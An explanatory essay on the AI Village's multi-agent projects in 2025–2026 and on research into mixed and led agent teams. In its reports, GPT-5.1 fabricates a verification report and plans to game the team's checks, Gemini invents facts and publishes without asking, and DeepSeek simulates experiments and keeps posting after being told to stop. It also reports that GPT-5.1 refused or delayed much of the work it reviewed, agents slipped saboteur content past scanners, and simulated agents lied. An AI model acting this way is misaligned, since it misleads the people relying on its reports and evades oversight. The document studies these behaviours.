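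This difference is poor evidence that newer agents are better at finding venues, because they didn't have to find one. Schiavo knew which places to suggest and could sign a contract. The agents' contribution was smaller but useful. Opus noticed that the address was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the mistake reached every flyer.

By the second day, the team's plans repeated each other across so many documents that Schiavo also asked the agents to remove the duplication. They immediately cut the plans down to one main document. Schiavo had to work from these documents every day, and she could tell the agents what was making her job harder. But the agents kept duplicating documents, and four days later the helper sheet existed in two versions.

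On Wednesday she objected to the team's rule against printing QR codes, and the agents reversed it within an hour. The rule may have reflected their preference for things that couldn't fail, and a QR code had failed in 2025. But without codes, guests would have had to type web addresses into their phones to use the stations. The agents deferred to her on the decision, and GPT-5.5 then decoded the printed codes to check them. On Friday Schiavo tested the codes at The Fold, along with the microphones, the projector and the wireless network.

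That test was possible only because the agents had finished the printed materials on Wednesday. In 2025, the team sent her the slides at the last minute. Her presence may also have caused part of this improvement, since she had a shopping trip on Thursday and needed to know what to print.

More than 70 people signed up, many after an email newsletter about the Village went out, and 15 came. The event was free, so people could sign up without committing to come, and the invitation gave only a few days' notice. The 2025 event drew 23 people, but Schiavo knew most of them, so that turnout isn't a high standard. Those who came in 2026 added 13 pieces of writing and other ideas to the Artifact Wall.

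### The two years side by side

| | Fundraiser 2025 | Fundraiser 2026 | Event 2025 | Event 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Roles** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work; o3 made the most requests | No lead agent; each agent had its own kind of task | o3 directed; the two Claude agents wrote to most of the venues | GPT-5.5 kept the plans; Claude Opus 4.8 ran the rehearsal and much of the live show |
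| **Duplication** | Two attempts at a donation page; many donation trackers | One shared donation file; masses of similar posts | Four agents searched for a list that didn't exist | Overlapping plans until Schiavo objected; helper sheet written twice |
| **Human help** | Visitors in the chat | One regular outside helper; organizers had to approve outreach | Visitors and organizers; Schiavo as host from the day before | Schiavo for a week, with $1,000 to spend |
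| **Result** | $1,984 from 26 supporters | $510 from 17 donors | 23 attendees | 15 attendees from more than 70 sign-ups |

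## Influence among agents without a leader, March to November 2026

In March 2026, the organizers gave the agents a game in which no agent held office, but a vote could remove one for the rest of the day. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) includes the rules. The agents had to build a browser role-playing game together. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game. The others, called villagers, had to keep those references out while making the role-playing game as ambitious as they could.

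An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed. The agents then had five minutes to discuss their suspicions and vote. An agent that lost the vote spent the day in a separate chat room, and everyone revealed their roles in a debrief at the end. The Village had 12 agents at the time, so the dice would produce two saboteurs a day on average.

### The vote against GPT-5

GPT-5 was never a saboteur in the game, but the other agents became wary of it because technical problems kept it from saying much on the first day. On the second day, as Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found an "EGG" pattern in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent sided with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologized.

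The script looked odd because its indentation was badly broken and spaces made up about 92 percent of the file. Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed this first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept telling the chat that the file urgently needed investigating. DeepSeek tried several times to find something meaningful in it before it saw the pattern. Tekofsky describes DeepSeek as looking for any reason to persecute GPT-5, but teammates had pointed DeepSeek to the file, and it may simply have hallucinated an answer to a question they kept asking.

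The evidence was very weak. Each agent had a one in six chance of being a saboteur, so a clue had to be five times as likely to come from a saboteur as from a villager before guilt was as likely as innocence. A message hidden in tens of thousands of spaces doesn't meet that standard, because anyone who tries enough ways of reading the spaces will eventually find a three-letter word.

Nearly all the votes in the game were unanimous, whoever made the accusation, so DeepSeek's success doesn't necessarily show that it was unusually persuasive. GPT-5 also didn't defend itself, so the other agents heard only one side of the case. DeepSeek's matter-of-fact style may still have helped, and it reportedly won the January election by insisting that it had a project ready, though it never showed the project to the others.

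### Evidence that anyone could check

The group voted out Claude Opus 4.5 four days later, again unanimously and within minutes. Opus 4.5 had added foods to the game with names like "farmFreshOmelet" and "dragonNestSouffle". A program that scanned new code for banned words flagged "omelet". Opus 4.5 defended the omelet items, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wouldn't accept them.

This time the group was right. The scanner had found a word that any agent could read, whereas GPT-5's supposed message depended on how DeepSeek read the spaces. The agents seem to have agreed just as readily in both cases, so whether they caught a saboteur or expelled an innocent agent depended mostly on how good the accuser's evidence was.

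The scanner belonged to the Village's second Opus 4.5 agent, which ran on Claude Code. The two agents were on opposite sides, and sharing a model did not protect the saboteur.

Refusals may have spread between agents as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to be a saboteur because the others might vote it out and stop it from building the game, though it presented this as an ethical decision. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Each later became a saboteur again and played along without hesitation. Tekofsky calls both the refusals and the later compliance contagious. That is possible, but the two models are closely related and might have reasoned the same way without contact.

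### Trust in the scanner

As the game went on, the villagers relied more on their checks. They banned more than 45 words and required two reviewers for every pull request (a proposed change to shared code). According to AI Digest, only two eggs got through in more than 300 pull requests.

Sonnet 4.5 added the first, a "primordial phoenix" hidden among 15 new enemies. A phoenix counts as an egg-laying creature, but it wasn't on the list. The villagers then banned phoenixes, griffins and dozens of similar animals. The next day Opus 4.6 tried salmon roe, caviar and a stew named after Humpty Dumpty, and the villagers caught all six of its references. On the last day it drew an egg instead of using words, by setting the curvature of a shape's corners, and put the drawing in 328 lines of otherwise useful code. The team repeatedly declared its defense perfect while the egg was in the game.

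A clean scan was enough to persuade others that Opus 4.6's code was harmless. An agent that writes a team's checks can therefore have a lot of influence without giving orders. On the first day, when GPT-5.1 was a saboteur, it planned to exploit this by writing the team's egg-scanning protocol, which would make it easier to add an egg later, but it backed out.

GPT-5.1 also abused the team's trust in checks more directly. AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* reports that during the game the model made up a verification report for a pull request that didn't exist. The model confessed, then began treating the code fetched from the repository as the final authority. This is a better rule than trusting reports from its teammates or itself.

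### Who directed whom in #rest

The game's votes show what a group will agree to, but not which agents usually steer it. The delegation chart in AI Digest's *GPT-5.2* gives some idea of this for 16 agents in #rest. A positive score again means that an agent made more requests than it received. These are some of the scores, with the number of chat messages each agent sent:

| Agent | Net requests per hour | Messages per hour |
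|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.0 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.2 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) | −0.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 | 6.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 directed others the most and also talked the most. Per message, it scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.5, so much of its lead came from talking more. But talking more didn't always mean directing more, since GPT-5.4 was the second most talkative agent and received more requests than it made.

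The chart suggests that a model's family is a poor guide to its role. DeepSeek-V3.2 is at the top, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at zero. The two Opus 4.5 agents differ by half a request per hour, but they had different software and separate memories, either of which could explain the gap.

Agents' scores also differed between rooms. Claude Opus 4.7 has +0.5 in AI Digest's chart for #best and zero in #rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro has zero in #best and −0.6 in #rest. Each agent had different goals and teammates in the two rooms.

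The chart leaves out influence other than requests, such as a false claim that other agents believe. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analyzing the Village's data. A useful project would trace particular claims from one agent's messages into the other agents' memories.

### Checkers, writers and a monitor

By June, some agents in #rest had settled into roles. GPT-5.2 verified things and posted what it called receipts, which listed file sizes, hashes and the exact code version. GPT-5.1 reviewed DeepSeek's videos and posted hashes for other agents' web pages. GPT-5.4 had arrived in March as lead designer of a version of the role-playing game, but according to AI Digest it spent the week testing the game and reporting bugs, some of which were only the result of stale browser tabs.

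GPT-5.5 behaved similarly in #best. It found that the program counting entries in a shared project was giving wrong totals, and wrote a correct one. Four GPT models in two rooms had drifted towards checking, so it is plausible that they share a tendency from training. But o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had posted hashes for files that didn't exist, so any such tendency is limited to the recent GPT models.

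In early June, Claude Opus 4.6 published sets of eight meditations on subjects such as gifts and vanished knowledge, as well as a poem made entirely of lines that Village agents had spoken. AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,000 essays on 3 July between 9:01 am and about 4:34 pm, an average of one every 27 seconds.

DeepSeek-V3.2 did monitoring and made announcements. It ran a campaign to get the Village's code repositories to adopt continuous integration (automated checks that run whenever someone changes the code). It reported inconsistent figures, giving the number of repositories as both 317 and 100, and adoption as both 8 percent and 50 percent within hours. Adoption did reach 50 percent on 2 July because a script added the checks in bulk.

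DeepSeek set the direction for this campaign, but its plan worked because other agents repaired it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did most of the merging and fixed the campaign's errors while DeepSeek narrated. GLM-5.2, which had just joined and was building a site about proverbs, fixed some of the broken templates faster than the official campaign did.

The two GPT agents also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro try to compile the game NetHack, though it still didn't work at the end of the week. Most agents used and commented on a site by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that gave each of them a personalized digital creature. The agents who wrote essays used their teammates' words as material, but there is little sign that the teammates needed the essays.

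Some of the output had no plausible user. During the San Francisco event in June, agents in #rest wrote 253 web pages documenting three hours. AI Digest reports that they reached a "2.000×" convergence at the end, which appears to be just 360 minutes divided by 180.

These roles look more like habits than specialization. A specialist does a job because the team needs it, and should do something else when the need changes. On 6 July, GPT-5.2 got the goal of maximizing YouTube views. It put its uploads on hold until it could prove that logged-out viewers could play them, and it kept producing receipts. When it exported its statistics, the channel had about 188 views in 28 days. GPT-5.5, whose goal was to attract daily users, carefully measured a tiny audience.

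GPT-5.2's habit of checking did little for its own channel, but it could still be useful to a team, since DeepSeek's campaign lacked that kind of checking.

### The assistant contest

From 29 June to 3 July, the agents in #best competed to be the best assistant. Each day, one agent invented a human character and gave the others work. On Friday, they had to discuss the week until they all agreed on a winner. They chose Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 second.

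The rules required full agreement, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The reasons the agents gave are more informative. The agents credited Opus 4.8 with the most approved work across the week and no major incidents, and called GPT-5.5 the team's "verification backbone".

Gemini 3.5 Flash did badly because it kept inventing facts. On Thursday, Claude Fable 5 played a printer preparing a festival program. Gemini gave her a false email address and a false street address, and told her that a shop had a particular paper in stock, which it later admitted it had never checked. On Friday, Claude Sonnet 5 played a bookseller. Gemini invented members of her staff, then published a page with the wrong raffle prize and a draft staffing table. It was the third time that day it had published something without asking.

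Several of the judges were Claude models, so they may have favored Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 also wrote the summary of a week in which it had played one of the clients. But the case against Gemini rests on whether a shop has the paper, which is a matter of fact rather than taste, and Gemini admitted to the inventions.

The agents also resisted a client's demand. Fable 5's printer wanted 5,000 copies of the program on a total budget of $9,500, but the team showed her the costs and persuaded her to accept 1,200 copies and a free digital version. In 2025, agents had often accepted a teammate's demand without working out the costs.

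Gemini's reputation also changed, as its teammates began to treat fabrication as a known problem with its work and kept looking for it. Nobody had been this suspicious of o3's statements during the search for the mailing list it had invented. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but several capable models had also played the game in March and still believed DeepSeek. The contest gave agents a reason to examine each result, because each client had to decide whether to use it.

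### Numbers, patterns and a manifesto

An AI Digest post subtitled "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing" covers persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's record contains many numbers and patterns, the most consequential being the egg it saw in GPT-5's spaces.

From July to early November, DeepSeek's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. It awarded itself points for these relationships on a scale it had made up, and once reported a relationship quality of "84.25 points (210.625% enhanced)". GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 repeatedly warned against scoring relationships. According to AI Digest, DeepSeek apologized, reworded its system and kept counting points.

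Checking the facts had more effect than objecting to the whole practice of scoring. DeepSeek reported that it had posted seven technical comments on GitHub, but Claude Opus 4.8 found that none of them had appeared. DeepSeek's score for itself then fell from 98 to about 30. The missing comments removed the reason for the points, whereas DeepSeek could agree with the general objection and keep scoring.

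DeepSeek's inaccurate reports could also damage other agents' work. It ran experiments comparing models for Kimi K2.6, then admitted that it had simulated some of the runs because it had no access to the models. But it also carried out more than 12,000 checks on Claude Opus 5's graph theory work, and others could confirm those checks by comparing hashes.

GPT-5.1 tried to influence the whole Village starting in July, when the organizers gave it the goal of maximizing ethical behavior there. It removed leaderboards and relationship scores from the agents' news site and held formal votes on whether Kimi's experiments could go ahead. Most of the votes ended in a refusal or a delay. It once treated confusion over whether it was Day 464 or 465 as a reason to stop.

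This caution gave GPT-5.1 influence mainly where other agents accepted its right to review their work. Many of its proposals still needed someone with permission to merge them. When it pushed a change directly to the repository for a paper by Claude Fable 5.1, Fable reversed the change.

Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto" to have irrefutable proof that an intelligent adversary was working against it through its computer. Kozobarich and Horwitz warn that the Gemini models' ways of seeing the world can "infect and influence" a group, as Gemini's bug reports seemed to do in 2025. In 2026, the organizers tried to have the group influence Gemini instead, by asking the other agents to help it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* calls the result a "9-Min Road to Recovery".

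The helpers could talk to Gemini and, on request, take over its computer. Gemini may therefore have recovered because it saw the machine work, rather than because the helpers argued it out of its belief. Still, peers who could demonstrate something had a better chance of changing its mind than another message that it was misclicking.

### The census in November

On 11 November, the agents began a census of the world's AI agents, this time with named leads, though they didn't all agree on who the leads were. AI Digest's *GPT-5* shows that GPT-5's memory of 20 November lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as co-leads, as does GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.1's memory of the same day lists Fable 5.2 as the sole lead and explicitly rules out Astra.

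Astra allowed only Claude Opus 4.8 to merge changes and only Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish the site. This protected the project from uncoordinated edits, but the checkers kept working without assignments until the leads told them to stop. GPT-5.2 replied that it would "stay idle unless assigned" and was mostly on standby in its next computer sessions. GPT-5.1 resolved to act only when a message named it and gave it a concrete task, and its last five recorded sessions all have titles about waiting for a task.

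DeepSeek was harder to stop. It kept posting that it was monitoring the project, including eight times after the leads' second request to stop. It did better with bounded tasks, reviewing 40 rows of data and redrafting dozens of summaries, though it also posted an audit that counted 1,059 violations using the wrong algorithm.

The leads reduced the chatter but also lost some of the benefit of having checkers, because an agent that waits for someone to mention it by name can't report a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Around the start of July, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had been most useful when they repaired DeepSeek's campaign.

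## Experiments on mixed and led teams, 2025 and 2026

Nobody ran the November census again without its leads, so there is no way to know whether the leads helped. Researchers outside the Village have made such comparisons by giving many teams the same task and changing one thing about the team. Most of these tasks are short and have a known answer. The agents start without old notes or broken accounts, and the researchers have already chosen their work for them.

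### Whether mixed teams beat their best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team can do as well as its strongest member. Four agents with no assigned roles answered separately, discussed the question for four rounds, and then chose the team's answer by majority vote. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to astronauts stranded on the Moon, an exercise psychologists also use with people. Only one agent received NASA's reasoning about the items. Some teams had four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, some had four GPT-4o-mini agents, and some had two of each.

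The teams did much worse than the expert alone. Over 30 runs, their rankings had 79 percent more error than the expert's when nobody told them who the expert was, and 82 percent more when the researchers did. Identifying the expert helped more in a task about choosing a student president, but the teams' error was still 74 percent larger than the expert's. Teams that mixed model families also did worse than their expert.

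The transcripts suggest that this happened because teammates compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater shouldn't move up the list because the astronauts' suits already controlled their temperature. A teammate called these points valid, but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors on two of the three tasks, while teams that deferred to the expert did better. The problem also grew as team size increased from two agents to four and then eight.

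The Village's agents also tend to merge ideas instead of choosing between them, most obviously in the Global Data Mosaic. But the experiment doesn't explain why o3's teammates accepted its mailing list. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely suffered because each teammate had already made its own ranking, which diluted the bad one. o3's teammates had no competing belief about the mailing list to average with o3's.

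The paper's best-known figure, a loss of up to 41.1 percent, comes from a second set of tests, in which teams of Claude and OpenAI models answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Pappu and colleagues measured the loss against an ideal team that always picks the member with the right answer. The best single model is a more practical comparison, and the teams nearly matched it on four benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the team scored 28 percent and the best model 29 percent. The team did clearly worse only on mathematics, where it scored 63 percent and the best model 73.5 percent.

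When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. So the teams could use expertise to some extent. But a team in practical use can't get this hint, because the researchers needed the answers to the questions to produce it.

These results fit Tekofsky's report that single agents did about as well as the whole Village. They don't show which of the Village's agents would have been enough by itself.

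### Why mixing helps with some tasks and hurts with others

Mixed teams do better when agents vote on an answer. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares teams of two to 16 agents on a test of formal logic. With four or more agents, mixed teams beat teams of the same size that used only the best single model. The largest gap was 14.28 percentage points, at eight agents.

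Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes add little to each other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this in debate teams of three to 30 agents, using 200 questions from each of three tests. Its formula has a ceiling for a team's effective size, which is roughly the number of independent agents the team is equivalent to. On hard questions from a general knowledge test, the ceiling was 1.18 for a single model and 1.86 for a mixture of Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so by this measure even a very large mixed team is equivalent to fewer than two independent agents. On a set of mathematics problems, the ceiling was 1.74 for a single model and 2.85 for the mixture.

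The choice of models in a team may also matter. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that picks models partly because they make different mistakes. Teams picked this way consistently did better than teams picked only for the quality of each model.

The Village seldom works this way. It came close with the coat hanger at the 2026 event, but a vote wouldn't have helped because all three guesses were wrong.

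Mixed teams do worse when the agents have to act together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests six mixed teams of three, with roles such as miner. Five of these teams combined different model families. Each model also played in a same-model team with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination than the average of their members' same-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six still had total scores close to their members' same-model average, because mixed teams usually did better on the parts that didn't require coordination.

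This is early evidence, with ten runs per team. Roles also affected the result, as one team did better when Gemini became the miner, though it still did worse than its single-model comparison. The finding is consistent with the Village's failed handovers, but those often had a simpler cause, such as o3's broken form, which a second Claude agent couldn't have opened either.

### Who follows whom

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze to solve. Each agent had a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but they could describe the maze however they liked. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

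The researchers ran each mixed pair at least 50 times. A pair usually did no better than its stronger model, though Claude Sonnet 4 may have been an exception. When it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1, the pair scored higher than either member did with a copy of itself, but the difference was within the margin of error. Same-model pairs had 40 percent lower odds of disagreeing than mixed pairs, which doesn't necessarily make them better. Grok 3 Mini did well partly because it challenged wrong moves.

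o3 and GPT-4.1-mini also did better as a pair when o3 spoke first. They averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. o3 normally began by listing what it could see, defining its coordinates and asking for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its less careful approach and planned only the next few steps.

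This supports the observation that an agent can steer a Village team by speaking early, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when the agents designed their leader. The stronger model also imitated the weaker one, which suggests that agents follow an opening message because it's there, not because they judge the speaker competent.

In the maze, o3 asked its partner for missing information, whereas in the Village it tended to make things up. The maze marked every unknown square with a question mark and supplied a partner that could fill it in, but nothing marked the gaps in o3's knowledge during the event project.

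Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion more directly in *Disagreements in Reasoning*. They used seven models, some of them both with and without explicit reasoning (thinking mode), for a total of ten versions. These versions tried to persuade each other in pairs. On general knowledge questions, they kept only those that the target model had first answered correctly. They then showed it another model's argument for a wrong answer and counted how often the argument persuaded it.

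Weaker models gave in more often, but the persuader's strength made little difference. This fits what happened in the Village, where an agent's teammates would agree to almost any request, whoever made it. Models were also easier to persuade on matters of opinion, which include most of the Village's plans.

Thinking mode made models harder to persuade. Persuaders did better when they showed the other model their reasoning, which raised the success rate from 46.3 to 65.8 percent in one comparison. Meaningless padding of the same length produced most of that gain, raising the rate to 62.3 percent, which casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the logic of the reasoning was responsible. Content did matter when it was clearly wrong, since reasoning taken from a different model lowered the rate to 32.4 percent.

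Village agents can't see each other's reasoning, but they can send long messages. If length alone persuades, agents that write long reports may have more influence over what their teammates believe. They don't necessarily direct the work, though. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the longest reports in the Village, but its teammates made more requests of it than it made of them.

The researchers also tested chains, in which one model persuades a second and the second persuades a third. Some chains persuaded the third model more often than the first model did directly. A false claim can therefore become more convincing as agents pass it on, which may partly explain what happened with the mailing list. The experiment doesn't cover the role that the agents' memories played there.

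Zhao and colleagues sort their results by ability and thinking mode instead of by developer, and leave open whether, for example, Claude models defer more readily to other Claude models.

### Elections with a shared resource

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentElect, a simulation that is the closest controlled counterpart to the Village's January election. In the standard version, eight agents live off a shared stock that works like the fish in a lake. If they take too much, the stock runs out and the simulation ends.

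In runs with an election, four of the agents are candidates. Their prompts give them attitudes that range from altruistic to competitive. The other four agents vote. A run lasts up to six cycles, and each cycle has the same steps:

1. Each candidate writes a policy for managing the stock.
2. The voters read the policies in random order and vote for one candidate. Whoever gets the most votes wins, even without a majority.
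3. All eight agents decide privately how much to take. They can see the winning policy but don't have to obey it.
4. The remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between one and three, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The winner, who alone can see what everyone took, reports on the harvest and opens a discussion. The report may be false. The agents then reflect, and they keep their memories for the next cycle.

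Across 640 runs, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total (the researchers' measure of social welfare) and survived 128.6 percent longer than groups without leaders. They also harvested 16.7 percent more and survived about 35 percent longer than groups whose leaders the researchers had appointed.

Appointing a good leader can work better than holding an election. The figure for appointed leaders is an average over all four attitudes, including competitive leaders who emptied the lake almost at once. Truthful groups of GPT-4o agents scored 220.6 with an appointed "prosocial" leader, who aimed to benefit the group, compared with averages of 178.6 with elected leaders and 118.1 without leaders. In some other settings, the best elected groups matched or beat those with an appointed prosocial leader. Elections helped mainly by keeping out bad leaders, as competitive candidates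 often got no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups also doesn't isolate the effect of leadership, because those groups had no written policy and no members with altruistic attitudes. A sensible rule about how much to take might have saved the lake even if nobody had been named leader.

None of the 640 runs by Faulkner and colleagues mixed model families. They tested eight kinds of group under honest and deceptive instructions, with ten repetitions each, which makes 160 runs each for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other 160 runs used larger groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents.

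AgentElect shows that models can tell candidates apart when their policies have different consequences. In the Village, nearly every voter seems to have approved of all three leading candidates, but none of those candidates proposed anything harmful. The simulation provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek's leadership helped, because a leader in AgentElect succeeds by getting others to take less, while DeepSeek needed its team to write a game and get an archive off its machine.

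### Trained leaders and orchestrators

*How to Train a Leader* (2025) describes a team in which only the leader is trained. The other agents each answer a question, and the leader learns to evaluate their answers and combine them into a better one. The team beat single models and other kinds of teams on three benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The trained leader also did better when it worked alone, so some of the team's gain probably came from the leader's improved problem solving.

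The result makes it more plausible that training can produce a useful leader, but it doesn't show whether the Village's attempt produced one. The Village's leader spent its week assigning software modules and ordering more tests. A model that is good at judging four answers to a mathematics problem may not be able to judge when a dashboard is finished.

A team may also need its strongest model only at the top. *Dr. MAS* (2026) compares two versions of a search team whose agents were trained together. One used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in all three roles. The other kept that model as the verifier but used Llama models less than half its size for searching and answering. They performed almost equally well, and the mixed version cost 41.8 percent less to run. This is encouraging for mixed families, though the roles were fixed and the agents had trained for them. In DeepSeek-V3.2's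 campaign in #rest, by contrast, the better checkers were below the agent giving directions.

Davidson and colleagues tested leadership that lasted one message. They had o3 send the first message in a maze conversation and then replaced it with a weak model, which did substantially better than if it had started the conversation itself. Bringing in o3 later helped less. If this holds for longer work, a Village team might get most of the benefit of a strong leader by having that leader write the plan on the first morning.

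*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of teams with a single agent across 260 configurations. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Teams and single agents had the same computing budget, so a team could not do better just by doing more work. In one kind of team, an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results. In another, the agents discussed the problem as equals. The table compares these two kinds of teams with a single agent on four of the six benchmarks.

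| Task | With an orchestrator | As equals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether a team had an orchestrator. Teams with an orchestrator beat teams that discussed the task as equals only in financial analysis, where agents could look into filings, news and other sources at the same time. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe and placed the materials, but a team with an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see.

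Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes similar coordination in the Village. When a GPT agent got stuck in a game they were testing, DeepSeek appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds.

Orchestrators may be more useful for catching mistakes. From agents' logs, Kim and colleagues estimate that the extra work caused by errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. A central check can fail when the coordinating agent itself makes the mistake, as happened with the Village's invented mailing list.

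Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This could also explain the Village's single-agent reruns. The Village's models have improved a great deal since 2025, and teams may become less useful as the models keep improving, unless the Village's goals also get harder. But the experiment doesn't show whether this applies to the Village, because each of the 260 systems used only one model and none had to run for weeks.

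### How often agents repeat work or ignore each other

The standard list of ways agent teams fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Pan and colleagues. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the study's first version covered 150 tasks in five software frameworks, and human experts identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports a later dataset of 1,642 records from seven frameworks. The failures fall into three groups: poor instructions or system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

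Pan and colleagues also tried giving agents clearer roles and better orchestration, but this wasn't enough to fix the problems. Similarly, in the Village, o3's teammates listed it as "Venue/logistics owner" in their notes, but the team still didn't get a venue.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list to the records of one system. The most common failure was an agent repeating its own earlier steps, at 15.7 percent. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 percent, and ignoring another agent's input 1.9 percent.

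Repeating a step is closer to GPT-4.1 trying the same dead link 40 times than to teammates duplicating each other's work. It may not be a failure, since 71 percent of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained repeated steps, compared with 59 percent of failed runs. The low figure for ignored input agrees with the Village's delegation data, in which agents nearly always accepted requests. But what counts as ignoring a teammate depends on how messages arrive. In many frameworks, the software puts one agent's output straight into the next agent's prompt. Gemini emailed its picture, so the software didn't put it straight into its teammates' prompts.

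All such counts depend on someone's judgment of what went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in up to about 60 percent of cases, experts disagreed about which step caused the failure. The mailing list case would be hard to attribute, because an expert could blame o3's invention, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empty file, or the whole team for ignoring the visitors' corrections.

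*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this last kind of failure, ignored corrections, alongside premature agreement and failed attempts to recover. All three have occurred in the Village, but these examples don't show how common they are there. The paper says its list still needs testing in more open-ended settings.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the Village in length. The researchers' company, Emergence AI, ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had persistent memories, more than 120 tools and a town hall where a proposal needed 70 percent of the vote. They had assigned roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator, but could act outside them. They needed energy to stay alive, and the rules forbade theft, violence and arson.

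Four towns used one model each. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents, and only three of the ten survived. The next table shows how many agents survived in each single-model town, and how often each model broke the rules there and in the mixed town.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
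|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Grok changed the most. Akkil and colleagues suggest that its better-behaved neighbors restrained it. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads the same way. This spread could also explain the difference even if the neighbors set no good example, because one punch in a town of ten Grok agents could start a chain of retaliation. The all-Grok town also died out within four days, so its figure covers only a short, violent period.

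The developers' figures conflict with Shaastra's account that Claude agents stayed honest in their own town but behaved differently in the mixed one. The all-Claude town had the most confirmed lies of any town. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have run out of credits when it still had some. The developers confirmed no lies by Claude agents in the mixed town, though there were only two of them to check. Those two agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, a very small increase from zero in the all-Claude town.

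The towns support the Village's evidence that the same model can act differently around different models, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in its two rooms. In the all-Claude town, 98 percent of 332 votes were in favor, compared with about half in the mixed town. The Village's mixed teams, however, are often unanimous, so the evidence doesn't show that mixing families produces or prevents agreement. Village agents share a goal and lose nothing when a teammate's idea wins, while agents in the towns were competing for what they needed to survive.

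As with the Village's mailing list, an official-looking record was enough to keep capable agents in the mixed town working on something that didn't exist. They approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked this as done, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, and the two Claude agents published a letter of welcome.

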